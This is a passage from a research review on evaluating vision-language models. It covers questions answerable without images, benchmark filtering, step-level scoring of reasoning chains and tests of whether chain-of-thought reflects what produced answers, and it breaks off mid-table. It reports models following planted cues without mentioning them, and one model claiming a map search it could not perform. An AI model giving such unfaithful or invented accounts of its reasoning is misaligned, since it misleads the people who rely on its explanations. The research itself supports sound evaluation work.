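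Without any video, Gemini-3.1-Pro, the strongest of the seven models, answered 58.2% of questions correctly on VideoMME, 61.1% on VideoMMMU and 63.4% on MMVU. Random choice would give 25.0%, 9.8% and 19.8%. Corrected for chance, the model's scores are about 44%, 57% and 54%. VideoMME's designers had removed questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video, but newer models can answer more of the remaining ones. Gemini-2.5-Pro had scored 53.3% on the same test. Benchmark designers therefore need to repeat this filtering as models improve.

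In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested five smaller models on 23,250 still-image questions from 18 benchmarks. Each model answered every question eight times, given only the text. Average accuracy was 51.2% on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, and 66.7% on AI2D, the school diagram benchmark. If all the questions had four options, the correction for guessing would lower these figures to about 35% and 56%.

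The share also varies widely by domain. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) covered ten domains, including chest X-rays, scanned documents and video frames. The images added 1.2 percentage points of accuracy in one domain and 77.3 in another. On 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five models was right without the image, though lucky guesses also raise this figure.

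Ahmed and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why ordinary training doesn't force a model to look. Training reduces cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives the reference answer a high probability. They prove that the best possible model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best possible model overall by exactly

*I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*) = *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*).

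Here *H* is the uncertainty about the answer *A*, first given only the question *Q* and then given the image *V* as well. The difference is the information that the image adds. Suppose the training questions ask for the colour of a banana, 90% of the bananas are yellow and 10% are green, and the image always shows which. Using the image can then reduce a model's uncertainty by at most 0.47 bits per question on average, compared with knowing only the proportions. If the colours were equally common, the reduction would be a full bit. When the question almost determines the answer, a model loses very little by not using the image.

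### Removing the questions that models answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. It runs every model in a comparison without the images, removes each question that any model answered correctly, and then tests all the models on the remaining questions with the images. They applied it to the three models and three benchmarks in the table above.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
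|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

The filter removed about three quarters of the questions, partly because of lucky guesses. With five options, a random guesser is wrong with probability 4/5, and three independent guessers are all wrong with probability (4/5)³, or 51%. The filter would therefore remove about 49% of the questions even if the text contained no clues, or 58% with four options.

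A rough calculation separates the two effects on MicroVQA. Suppose that for a share *t* of the questions, at least one of the three models can answer from the text, and that all three guess independently on the rest. Then *t* + (1 − *t*) × 0.488 = 0.770, which gives *t* = 55%. But models tend to choose the same wrong options, as Degtiarev and colleagues found on MMStar, so their guesses remove fewer questions than independent guesses would. If all three always made the same guess, *t* would be 71%.

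The filter also distorts the scores on the questions that remain. B-Clean keeps only questions that the model answered wrongly without the image, so whenever the model repeats its answer with the image, it is wrong again. A model that gave the same answers with the images as without them would score 0%. GPT-5.1's score of 15.4% on MicroVQA, which is below the 20% expected from random guessing, therefore does not mean that the images made the model worse.

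Questions with faulty reference answers are also likely to remain, because a model that gives the right answer won't match a wrong reference. If 5% of MicroVQA's reference answers were wrong, 52 questions would be affected. If all 52 remained, they would make up more than a fifth of the 240 questions that remain.

B-Clean changed the order of the models on two benchmarks, but both changes are too small to mean much. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on both, ending up about 10 questions apart on MedXpertQA-MM and 5 apart on MMMU-Pro. Gemini-3-Pro stayed first throughout. Asadi and colleagues warn that the filtered scores should only be used to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

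Repeated runs make a better filter. Yuan and colleagues removed a question only if average accuracy over the 40 text-only responses was above 50%, or above 80% for yes-or-no questions. Independent random guesses would almost never reach those thresholds. The filter removed 40.7% of the questions. They then dropped faulty questions and those that nearly every model got right, which left 7,262. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3% on the reduced set, but their ranking hardly changed (its rank correlation with the full-set ranking was 0.98). A high correlation was to be expected because the models ranged from very small to frontier ones, and models with similar scores could still change places. Even so, questions that don't need the image seem to inflate scores much more than they change the overall ranking.

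### Covering or replacing what the question asks about

Removing the whole image shows whether the model's answer depends on it. Covering or changing one part can show which details the model relies on. In the growth-chart example, a researcher could shift the 50th-percentile curve up by 4 cm and check whether the answer also rises by 4 cm.

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, ran such tests on seven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They mainly used POPE, the yes-or-no test of whether objects appear in a picture. Without any image, accuracy fell to between 50% and 57%, which is close to chance, so the models did use the pictures. But with three quarters of the picture blacked out, they still got 76% to 81% right.

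The researchers then took questions where the object was present and hid only that object.

| What happened to the object | How often the models answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% to 99% |
| Its exact outline blacked out | 67% to 94% |
| A rectangle around it blacked out | 44% to 84% |
| Replaced by an unrelated object (six models) | 27% to 63% |

Blacking out an object's exact outline leaves a silhouette, and a dog-shaped silhouette at the end of a lead is good evidence of a dog. Covering the object with a rectangle removes this clue, and the "yes" rate fell further. The replacement test is the strictest because the right answer becomes "no", unless another object of the same kind remains in the picture. The best model still said "yes" 27% of the time. Lan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on the surrounding scene. For instance, a model may report a glove in a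 photograph of a baseball field because gloves are common there.

Accuracy also did not show when the models became less confident. Hiding the object narrowed the gap between the probabilities of "yes" and "no", often without changing the answer. When Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as an option, six of the seven models never chose it, even with no image.

Ahmed and colleagues replaced the entire image with a black one, another from the same domain or one from a different domain. Unmodified models gave mirage answers to between 45% and 88% of these inputs. The researchers then trained the models to decline all three kinds of input, and the rate fell to between 3% and 18%. Most of the remaining errors involved images from the same domain, such as another patient's X-ray. However, the training also led one model to refuse between 3.5% and 25% of questions whose image was correct, across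 four runs.

### Evidence that models do use images

Some benchmarks have few questions that can be answered from the text alone. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, took 540 images from existing benchmarks and tested six open models on the original questions. The models got 40% to 69% right with the images and 5% to 9% without them. The scores without images are far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. The researchers also had Gemini-2.5-Pro write new questions from the images alone. On these questions, accuracy without the images was 2.2% to 3.9%.

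The new questions are hard. Human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of Gemini's answers to them, and the best of eleven models reached 42.0% accuracy with the images. Low accuracy also makes the mirage score misleading. The small model Phi-4 Multimodal scored 3.0% without the images and 10.0% with them, which gives a mirage score of 30%. This ratio is high because the model did badly with the images, even though it could answer almost no questions from the text alone. Reporting the two accuracies and the chance rate separately avoids this problem.

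*Humanity's First Exam* adds evidence from current models. Of its 544 questions, 316 come with images, and many of these cannot be answered from the text alone, such as how many mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The best five models still scored 96% to 98% overall on a single try and averaged about 86% on the stricter test of consistency. A model could hardly pass that test by guessing from the text, because different versions of a question can have different pictures and answers. The evidence is indirect, since no run left out the images for comparison, but the scores are hard to explain unless the models used them.

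The errors suggest that these models use the image but misread details. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73% to visual perception. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). A second judge model, Gemini 4 Carbon, put the perceptual share at 72%. Another 8%, according to the first judge, came from answering the familiar version of a question or accepting a false premise, which is closer to answering without using the image. The benchmark's builders chose questions that some model had failed, so errors are probably rarer on ordinary pictures.

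Longer reasoning did little to correct the misreadings. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones.

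## How often does a correct answer rest on faulty reasoning?

A model can misread part of an image and still give the right answer. Measuring how often this happens requires checking the reasoning as well as the answer. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-4V, an early VLM from OpenAI, in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*. They used 207 questions from the Image Challenge, a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz for physicians with five possible answers per question.

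GPT-4V was prompted to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason step by step to an answer, each in its own section. Nine physicians read the responses in their own specialties, with the journal's answer and explanation at hand. They marked each section correct, partially correct or incorrect.

GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly (169 of 207). The physicians scored 77.8% without reference works, which is not significantly different, and 95.2% with them. But in 35.5% of GPT-4V's correct answers, the physicians found a flaw in at least one section. GPT-4V therefore answered about 53% of all questions correctly with no flaw found (0.816 × (1 − 0.355)).

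Most of the flaws were in reading the image. Among the correct answers, 27.2% had a flaw in the image description, 12.4% in the reasoning and 8.9% in the medical knowledge. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions seen from different angles had the same cause.

Many of the flaws may have been small. The guidelines reserved "incorrect" for reasoning that led to a wrong conclusion, so the physicians presumably marked the flawed reasoning behind correct answers as "partially correct". That label also covers skipped steps and minor logical slips. Nobody graded the physicians' own explanations, so there is no human rate to compare with the 35.5%.

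Only one physician rated each response, but additional physicians rated the 34 internal medicine cases again. Jin and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.698 for the reasoning, 0.562 for the medical knowledge and 0.470 for the image description, which also had the most flaws. If two physicians each marked 27% of the descriptions as flawed, they would agree on 61% by chance, and a kappa of 0.47 would mean that they agreed on 79%.

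### Medical studies of newer models

Studies of newer models also find the opposite mismatch, where a model reads the image correctly but gives the wrong answer. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) describes a chest X-ray on which GPT-5 noted a slender heart and low diaphragms, both signs of overinflated lungs, but concluded that the X-ray was normal. A radiologist who read the model's reasoning could notice the contradiction.

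Explanations can also get worse without a loss of accuracy. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* describes an earlier test of GPT-4 Turbo with Vision on Japan's radiology board examination. The model did no better than its text-only counterpart, and radiologists rated its responses significantly lower when it had the images.

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) checks for right answers with wrong reasons. The researchers asked models whether a medical image showed anything atypical and, if so, what. GPT-5 then judged whether the explanation matched the known abnormality. It didn't have to find the abnormality itself, because its prompt named it. A model that answers "yes" because of a harmless shadow gets the yes-or-no question right but fails this check.

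### How to score a reasoning chain

A longer chain needs a more detailed method. The scorer splits the chain into steps, usually sentences or lines, and labels each one. A step that describes the image should match what the image shows, and a step that draws a conclusion should follow from the steps before it. A program then combines the labels into one score.

A chain's overall score depends on how the metric combines the step scores. Suppose a model answers the growth-chart question in four steps, misidentifies a curve in the second, and gets the other three right. If a good step scores 1 and a bad one 0, the average is 0.75, the minimum is 0 and the maximum is 1. Averaging lets the good steps make up for the misreading, while taking the minimum fails the whole chain.

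*VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared these options by having a small VLM write eight solutions to each question and selecting the highest-scoring one. Without selection, the VLM averaged 32.8% across seven benchmarks. Accuracy rose to 41.1% with the average of the step scores, 40.4% with the minimum and 35.9% with the maximum. The maximum did worst because the opening step of most solutions scored close to 1.

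A strict rule also favours short chains. If each step has an independent 95% chance of being right, 74% of six-step chains contain no error, but only 36% of twenty-step chains do. Comparing models by their share of flawless chains can therefore penalise the model that writes out more steps.

The labels can come from people, from a comparison with an expert's chain or from a judge model.

| Method | What it compares each step with | Main weakness |
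|---|---|---|
| People label the steps | The image, the question and usually the reference answer | It is slow, and people disagree |
| Matching with an expert's chain | The evidence that the expert cited | True evidence that the expert left out earns no credit |
| A judge model labels the steps | The image, as the judge reads it | The judge can misread the image too |

A judge may also accept a false claim because the text around it sounds plausible. *Med-StepBench* (2026) measured how well models detect false statements about medical images. It scored them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged statements that were false) and recall (the share of false statements that the model flagged). Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.57 when the statements came with rationales written by clinicians.

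### Human labels for every step

Wang, Gao and colleagues also built VisualProcessBench, a collection of 2,866 solutions that four VLMs wrote for questions from five benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. Thirteen people labelled 16,585 of the 26,950 steps as correct, 7,691 as wrong and 2,674 as neutral, meaning that they contained no reasoning or new information. Of the non-neutral steps, 32% were wrong. This figure doesn't measure how often correct answers rest on faulty reasoning, because the collection isn't limited to solutions with correct answers, and one early misreading can make several later steps wrong.

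The labelling took 39 person-days, at about 690 steps per person per day. That is roughly 40 seconds per step in an eight-hour day, which is fast for mathematical reasoning about diagrams. The researchers reviewed about 10% of the solutions and sent batches with errors back to the annotators.

In earlier benchmarks, scorers had to find only the first wrong step, but newer models sometimes correct their own mistakes. Suppose a model misreads the growth chart in step 2, corrects the reading in step 4 and makes an arithmetic error in step 6. A scorer who labels only the first error would record step 2 and miss step 6, the only error that still affects the answer. Scorers in VisualProcessBench must therefore find every wrong step.

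Models were poor at telling correct reasoning steps from wrong ones. Wang, Gao and colleagues calculated F1 separately for correct and wrong steps and averaged the two, so a model could not score well by approving every step. Random guessing scores 50 out of 100. The open model InternVL2.5-8B scored 76.8 on correct steps but only 19.2 on wrong ones, because it rarely called a step wrong, and its average was 48.0. GPT-4o averaged 60.3.

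Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, tested newer judges on the same steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 67.1. They also found that misreading the image was the main cause of wrong steps. A low step score doesn't show whether the solver misread the image or reasoned badly, so they made the solver list the visual facts each step relied on. A separate model extracted facts from the image, and the judge received these too. If the two lists disagreed, the program moved the scores of the image-dependent steps towards neutral. With this method, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only to 68.6, but Qwen3-VL-235B went from 58.5 to 65.5.

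Most step scorers learn from automatic labels because human ones are expensive. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule for assigning these labels. A model continues the solution from a given step 16 times, and the step counts as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer.

This rule brings back the problem of lucky answers. If a wrong step leaves the model guessing among four options, at least one of 16 independent guesses will be right with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or 99%. Even if each continuation had a 10% chance of success, the rule would accept the wrong step 81% of the time. Li and colleagues found that steps with very few successful continuations were unreliable training examples, partly because a model can correct an earlier mistake later in the chain.

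### Comparison with an expert's chain

*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared VLMs with three top players of GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a street-level photograph was taken. The three players, including the 2025 world champion, wrote 800 reasoning chains for 500 scenes, citing clues such as road markings, utility poles and soil.

A language model scores each point in a VLM's chain from 0 to 100 by how well it matches evidence in the expert's chain, and the average is the precision. It also scores the expert's points against the VLM's chain in the same way to get the recall, and F1 combines the two.

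| Who wrote the chain | Correct country | Chain F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts, compared with each other | 90.0% to 97.3% | 56.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 43.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4% | 40.2 |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 42.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8% | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.4% | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 58.4% | 24.0 |
| Language model given the location but no image | – | 18.1 |

The large proprietary models beat the small open ones on both country accuracy and reasoning-chain score, but among the proprietary models, differences in accuracy don't always match differences in chain score. GPT-4.1 named the right country 13 points less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet their chains scored about the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country about as often as the weakest of the three experts, but its chains scored 13 points below the experts' average.

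Part of that gap comes from false or useless steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed one scene in Ukraine and wrote that a search on Google Maps had confirmed the exact location, although it had no access to tools. Other chains cited blue skies or well-kept roads, which are found in many countries. The models also missed small details that the experts used, such as distant snow poles.

But F1 mainly measures whether two chains cite the same evidence, not whether the reasoning is sound. Under the graders' guidelines, "white outer lines typical of Africa" agrees with "white outer lines typical of the Middle East", even though the conclusions differ. The experts also sometimes used the game's compass, which the models did not have.

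The automatic scores correlated at 0.69 with the experts' grading. When Talreja and colleagues switched to a method in which a VLM also checked each point against the image, the correlation fell to 0.50. The experts were grading how well two chains matched, and the new method also changed how the program calculated precision and recall, so the drop doesn't show that the image was unhelpful.

### Checking the steps that describe the image

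*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) uses Claude 4 Sonnet as a judge, without reference chains. The judge first describes the image, then separates perception steps, which describe the image, from reasoning steps, and checks whether each perception step is grounded. The main result is the unfaithful perception rate, the share of perception steps that are not grounded.

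On three perception benchmarks, the rate for ThinkLite-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters, was 8.4% (MMVP), 13.4% (MMEvalPro) and 22.0% (HallusionBench). Its accuracy was lowest on MMVP, at 35.0%, even though it made the fewest ungrounded claims there. With three perception steps per chain, a rate of 13.4% per step would put at least one misreading in 35% of chains if the errors were independent. The true share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster, and it would include chains with wrong answers as well as correct ones.

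Uppaal and colleagues then had models rewrite the steps that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had flagged as ungrounded. The table shows results for four small models on MMVP before and after the rewriting.

| Model | Perception steps not grounded | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLThinker | 11.8% → 2.3% | 50.7% → 47.7% |
| Ocean-R1 | 8.2% → 1.4% | 41.3% → 41.7% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 8.4% → 1.7% | 35.0% → 39.7% |
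| MM-Eureka | 6.9% → 3.1% | 30.7% → 37.3% |

Before the rewriting, the most accurate model had the highest rate of ungrounded steps, and the least accurate had the lowest. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but measuring accuracy clearly could not replace checking the steps. The rewriting made every model's descriptions better grounded but lowered OpenVLThinker's accuracy.

To test the judge, two of the paper's authors labelled 300 chains. The intraclass correlation (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.93 for the number of perception steps and 0.69 for the number of ungrounded ones. On questions from ScienceQA, the correlation for ungrounded steps was only 0.56. These correlations compare counts per chain, so the judge and a person could agree that a chain had one ungrounded step while choosing different steps.

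In *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?*, Sule, Ince and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade the reasoning in solutions to pattern puzzles. Qwen3-VL-Flash chose the right answer 89% of the time, but its reasoning averaged only 50 out of 100 for logical consistency. Gemini 3 Pro got every answer right and averaged 90, though the judge came from the same model family. The researchers had also used both models to write training solutions, giving them the correct answer in the prompt. If the graded solutions came from that set, the accuracy figures are weak evidence of what the models could solve on their own.

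### Choosing the valid chain

In *MM-CoT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), models choose a reasoning chain instead of writing one. (The benchmark is unrelated to the older MM-CoT model.) Each question about an image offers four short chains, each describing a starting condition, an event and an outcome. Only one chain is both grounded in the image and logical. The others mention something that is not in the picture or contain an implausible cause or order of events.

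GPT-5 chose the valid chain 63.6% of the time in the single-step setting and 44.6% in the multi-step setting, while people scored 87.6% and 79.8%. When GPT-5 wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its scores rose to 71.6% and 57.4%.

Without the images, GPT-5 fell to 14.6% and 9.0%, so it could not find the valid chain from the text alone. Both scores are far below the 25% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the wrong chains sounded more plausible or that some responses contained no usable choice.

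As in other multiple-choice tests, a model could reject the faulty chains in MM-CoT and still make similar mistakes when producing its own.

### Objections to scoring the reasoning

A valid chain may differ from the reference chain. In GeoRC, even top players reached an F1 of only 56.7 when compared with each other. A model that cites the vegetation when the expert cited the road signs may be just as right. A low F1 is therefore weak evidence against a single chain, although a consistent gap over hundreds of scenes is stronger. Comparing a model's chain with the closest of several expert chains would help, and GeoRC has three chains for 150 of its scenes. Checks against the image itself avoid this problem, because a chain that mentions a road sign that isn't there is wrong whatever the expert wrote.

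Disagreement between raters is a more serious problem for the GPT-4V study. Suppose a physician flags a share *s* of truly flawed responses and a share *f* of sound ones. If the physician flags 35.5% in total, the true share of flawed responses is (0.355 − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). That would be 26% if *s* = 80% and *f* = 20%, and 47% if *s* = 70% and *f* = 5%. The exact figure is uncertain, but flaws would be common in either case.

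The raters may have missed real flaws more often than they reported flaws that weren't there. Across the nine specialties, the physicians who answered more of the questions correctly also tended to find more flaws in GPT-4V's correct answers. Still, a single rating is not enough to conclude that an individual response is flawed, and a difference of a few points between two models could be due to the choice of raters.

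The answer alone is enough for some uses. Someone sorting holiday photographs by country can use Gemini 2.5 Pro's guesses without reading its explanations if its accuracy on similar photographs is high enough. The explanation is also unnecessary when another test can easily confirm the answer. Also, a flaw in the written reasoning doesn't prove that the answer came from flawed reasoning, since the text may not reflect how the model reached it.

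The explanation matters when people use it to decide whether to trust the answer. An investigator who has to show where a photograph was taken needs evidence that others can find in the picture, so a made-up map search is useless. If GPT-4V gives a correct diagnosis but describes the scan wrongly, a physician who checks the description against the scan may reject the diagnosis, and one who doesn't may copy the error into the patient's record.

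## Does the written reasoning show what produced the answer?

A reasoning chain can be grounded and consistent but still unfaithful. For example, a model might recall the growth-chart height from its training data but describe tracing the curve. Even careful readers can't detect this from the text, because a model that did trace the curve could write the same words.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that the written steps in a faithful chain of thought must affect the answer, and the answer must depend on them rather than on some other cause. The chain must also disclose every important cause of the answer, though not every internal computation. They add that the reasoning should be sound, but don't treat this as strictly necessary, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

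Written reasoning can leave out some of what produced an answer, partly because a model computes many things in parallel while text presents steps in order. Barez and colleagues cite the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined an approximate lookup with exact addition, but it described only adding digit by digit and carrying.

Researchers therefore test faithfulness by planting a cue, editing the written reasoning or altering the visual evidence, and then checking how the answer and the explanation change.

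### Planting a cue

A cue points to one answer without changing the evidence, as when a researcher adds "I think it's 104 cm" to the growth-chart question. If the model then switches from 100.5 to 104 cm but its written reasoning describes only reading the curve, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer.

In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) ran such tests on 100 questions about which of two objects in a picture is closer to the camera. The text cues were a hint, asterisks around one option and the order of the options. The image cues were a hint written on the picture, a thicker box around one object and the objects' left-right position. Each question came in two versions, one with the cue favouring the right answer and one with it favouring the wrong answer. When a model's answer followed the cue, GPT-4.1 classified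 the chain of thought as giving the cue as a reason, mentioning but dismissing it, or never mentioning it.

Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, named the cues much more often than other models, which almost never did. But even they mentioned image cues less often than text cues, and they hardly ever gave box thickness or position as a reason. One of them, o4-mini, may name cues more often than was measured, because OpenAI releases only a summary of its reasoning.

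Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models are more likely to report a cue if it sounds like a legitimate reason. When telling water birds from land birds, all the models gave the background as a reason at significant rates. When judging whether a celebrity's hair was blond, none gave the person's gender as a reason, although it influenced their answers and many of their reasoning chains mentioned it.

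In some chains, the model reasoned correctly and then switched to the answer that the cue favoured. In one, it wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. A reader can spot such a contradiction even if the chain never mentions the cue. However, these switches were less common with image cues, which the chains also mentioned least often.

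Newer models contradict themselves too. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked models how much of an object must be a given colour for the object to count as that colour, then showed them partly coloured outline drawings. For objects with a typical colour, GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases. In one response it set the threshold at 50%, noted that an apple was mostly white and still answered "red". When asked, GPT-5-mini could estimate the coloured share accurately.

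People broke their stated rules as well. Participants who stated a threshold at the start chose 60% on average, but they switched to the colour name at about 33%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to people overestimating coloured areas, and report that people followed the threshold inferred from their own answers more than 80% of the time, which is an easier standard than the stated rule. Comparing familiar objects with abstract shapes that have equal amounts of colour gives a fairer contrast between models and people. The models followed their rules 5 to 32 percentage points less often for the familiar objects, while people showed no clear difference.

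### Mentioning a cue and resisting it

A model that mentions cues more often doesn't necessarily resist them better. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) measured both on the same questions. In its main comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had to name the colour of a polygon. Marks on the image indicated a wrong option, and in a second condition a text hint indicated the same option. The table covers 50 scenes that the model had answered correctly without cues.

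| Response | Misleading image cue | Misleading image and text cues |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a cue and mentioned one | 4 | 43 |
| Followed a cue without mentioning any (silent failure) | 40 | 6 |
| Resisted and mentioned a cue | 3 | 0 |
| Resisted without mentioning any | 3 | 1 |

Adding the text hint raised targeted errors, in which the model chose the endorsed wrong option, from 88% to 98%. Silent failures fell from 80% to 12%. The two rates are linked by

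silent failures = targeted errors × (1 − share of those errors that mention a cue).

The share of errors that mentioned a cue rose from 4 of 44 to 43 of 49, so silent failures fell from 40 to 6. A developer who tracked only silent failures would have reported a large improvement, even though the model was wrong more often. Evaluations therefore need to report both how often a model follows a cue and how often it mentions one.

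They also need to record which cue the model's explanation mentions. Among the explanations for the 49 errors with both cues, 35 mentioned only the text hint and eight mentioned the marks on the image. The model may not have identified the marks as such, or it may have identified them and left them out of its explanation.

Asking the model to give its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues did not reliably help. On 40 polygon scenes, this prompt reduced silent failures from six to none, but the model still made 39 errors. On 65 recoloured photographs, it raised the error rate from 83.1% to 95.4%.

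Rahimiakbar and colleagues present the main result as a counterexample, not a general law. They chose this comparison after the fact, and the four open models in the study have only 4 to 9 billion parameters. The 95% interval for the 10-point rise in errors runs from 2 to 18 points, but it includes zero after correction for all 24 comparisons. The fall in silent failures is much larger. Three of the four models showed the same pattern on polygons, but on recoloured photographs both targeted errors and silent failures rose in all four. The text hint made the cues both stronger and easier to mention, so the experiment can't show that mentioning a cue causes errors.

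In exploratory runs, small commercial models differed in whether they mentioned the cues they followed. GPT-6 Luna followed the cues on 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity and never mentioned them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned them every time.

### Is a chain unfaithful if it omits a cue?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain that omits a cue may be incomplete without being false. They studied text-only models and used hints such as a wrong answer attributed to a Stanford professor. To find out whether the hint worked through the chain, they combined questions and chains from different runs. Let *x* be the question, *x*ₕ the question with the hint, *c* and *c*ₕ the chains the model wrote for each, and *p* the probability it gives the hinted answer. Averaged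 over questions,

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

The indirect effect measures the influence of the chain that the model wrote after seeing the hint, with the hint itself removed from the question. With the professor hint, this effect was above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the chains did not mention the hint. The chains therefore helped to produce the answers. This offers a reader only limited reassurance, because such a chain supports the professor's answer without showing that the hint prompted it.

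Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains per question and found that, for one model, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the professor was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that models often leave the hint out for brevity. But if each chain independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance across 16 chains would already be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. People usually read one chain, so the rate for a single chain matters more to them.

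### Editing the chain

If a chain of reasoning produced the answer, changing the chain should change the answer. *Be Faithful When Response* (2026) describes a test that removes one unit of reasoning at a time from a chain with a correct answer. The researchers then give the model the shortened chain with the original image and question, and count how often its answer becomes wrong.

Results from editing tests can be misleading whether or not the answer changes. If someone deletes "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain about the square root of 144, a model can still reach 12 by another route, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the step had no effect on the original answer. A changed answer is also ambiguous, because the model may be reacting to text that it would never have written. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of medical VLMs, warns that models may follow whatever text they are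 given, and argues that editing tests have to control for this.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues showed experimentally how large that problem can be. They gave 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and had it continue from different texts they supplied.

| Text supplied before the final answer | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The model's chain from the run with misleading cues | 3 |
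| Its chain from a run without cues | 30 |
| Only its answer from the run without cues | 38 |
| Its chain from the run without cues, with the answer removed | 1 |

Replacing the misled chain with the clean one raised the score from 3 to 30, but giving the answer alone raised it more, and the clean chain hardly helped once the answer was removed. An editing test therefore needs a comparison with the answer alone, because a gain from swapping chains may come from the answer rather than the reasoning. The edited chains contained mostly general strategies, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from detailed visual reasoning.

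### A false claim in the model's own reasoning

Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, tested whether models use the image to correct their reasoning. They began the model's reasoning with one false sentence, such as one giving the wrong colour for a bathroom wall, and let the model continue. They tested ten open models on 3,000 questions, and counted only the questions that a model answered correctly both without an inserted sentence and with a true one. Accuracy was 94% to 96% with a neutral sentence in the same place, so inserting a sentence did little harm by itself.

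The table shows how often the models still reached the right answer after the false sentence. In the last column, text with the same evidence replaced the image.

| Questions about | Evidence in the image | Evidence in text |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 50% | 86% |
| Charts | 69% | 79% |
| Mathematics problems | 78% | 87% |

Models recovered only 47.5% of the time even when they had given the right answer a probability above 99% without the false sentence, so uncertainty about the picture does not explain the low figure for photographs. The models that accepted the false claim still directed attention (the mechanism that weights different parts of the input) to the object in question, but their reasoning almost never included any doubt about the claim.

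This experiment gives evidence for and against reading chains to learn what produced an answer. The written claim changed many answers, so the chain had an effect. But in more than half of the recoveries, the model used the true fact without noting that the earlier sentence was false. In 742 of the 2,914 responses where the reasoning settled on the false answer, the model then gave the correct one, so someone who had read only the reasoning would have mispredicted the model's answer.

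The effect also depends on where the false sentence appears. When Lyu and colleagues moved it from the reasoning chain to the user's prompt, Kimi-VL's recovery rate on photographs rose from 17% to 64%, while Gemma 4's fell from 84% to 37%. Testing one placement therefore can't replace testing the other.

### Changing the visual evidence

Some VLMs zoom in on parts of the image as they reason and add the enlarged crops to the reasoning chain, where they look like evidence the reader can inspect. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the crops affect the answer by replacing them with crops of the wrong region. In a separate test, they had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the written steps. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on V\*Bench and HR-Bench 4K, which uses very high-resolution images.

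| Model | Benchmark | Wrong crops | Mistakes in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | V\*Bench | −1.05 | −13.09 |
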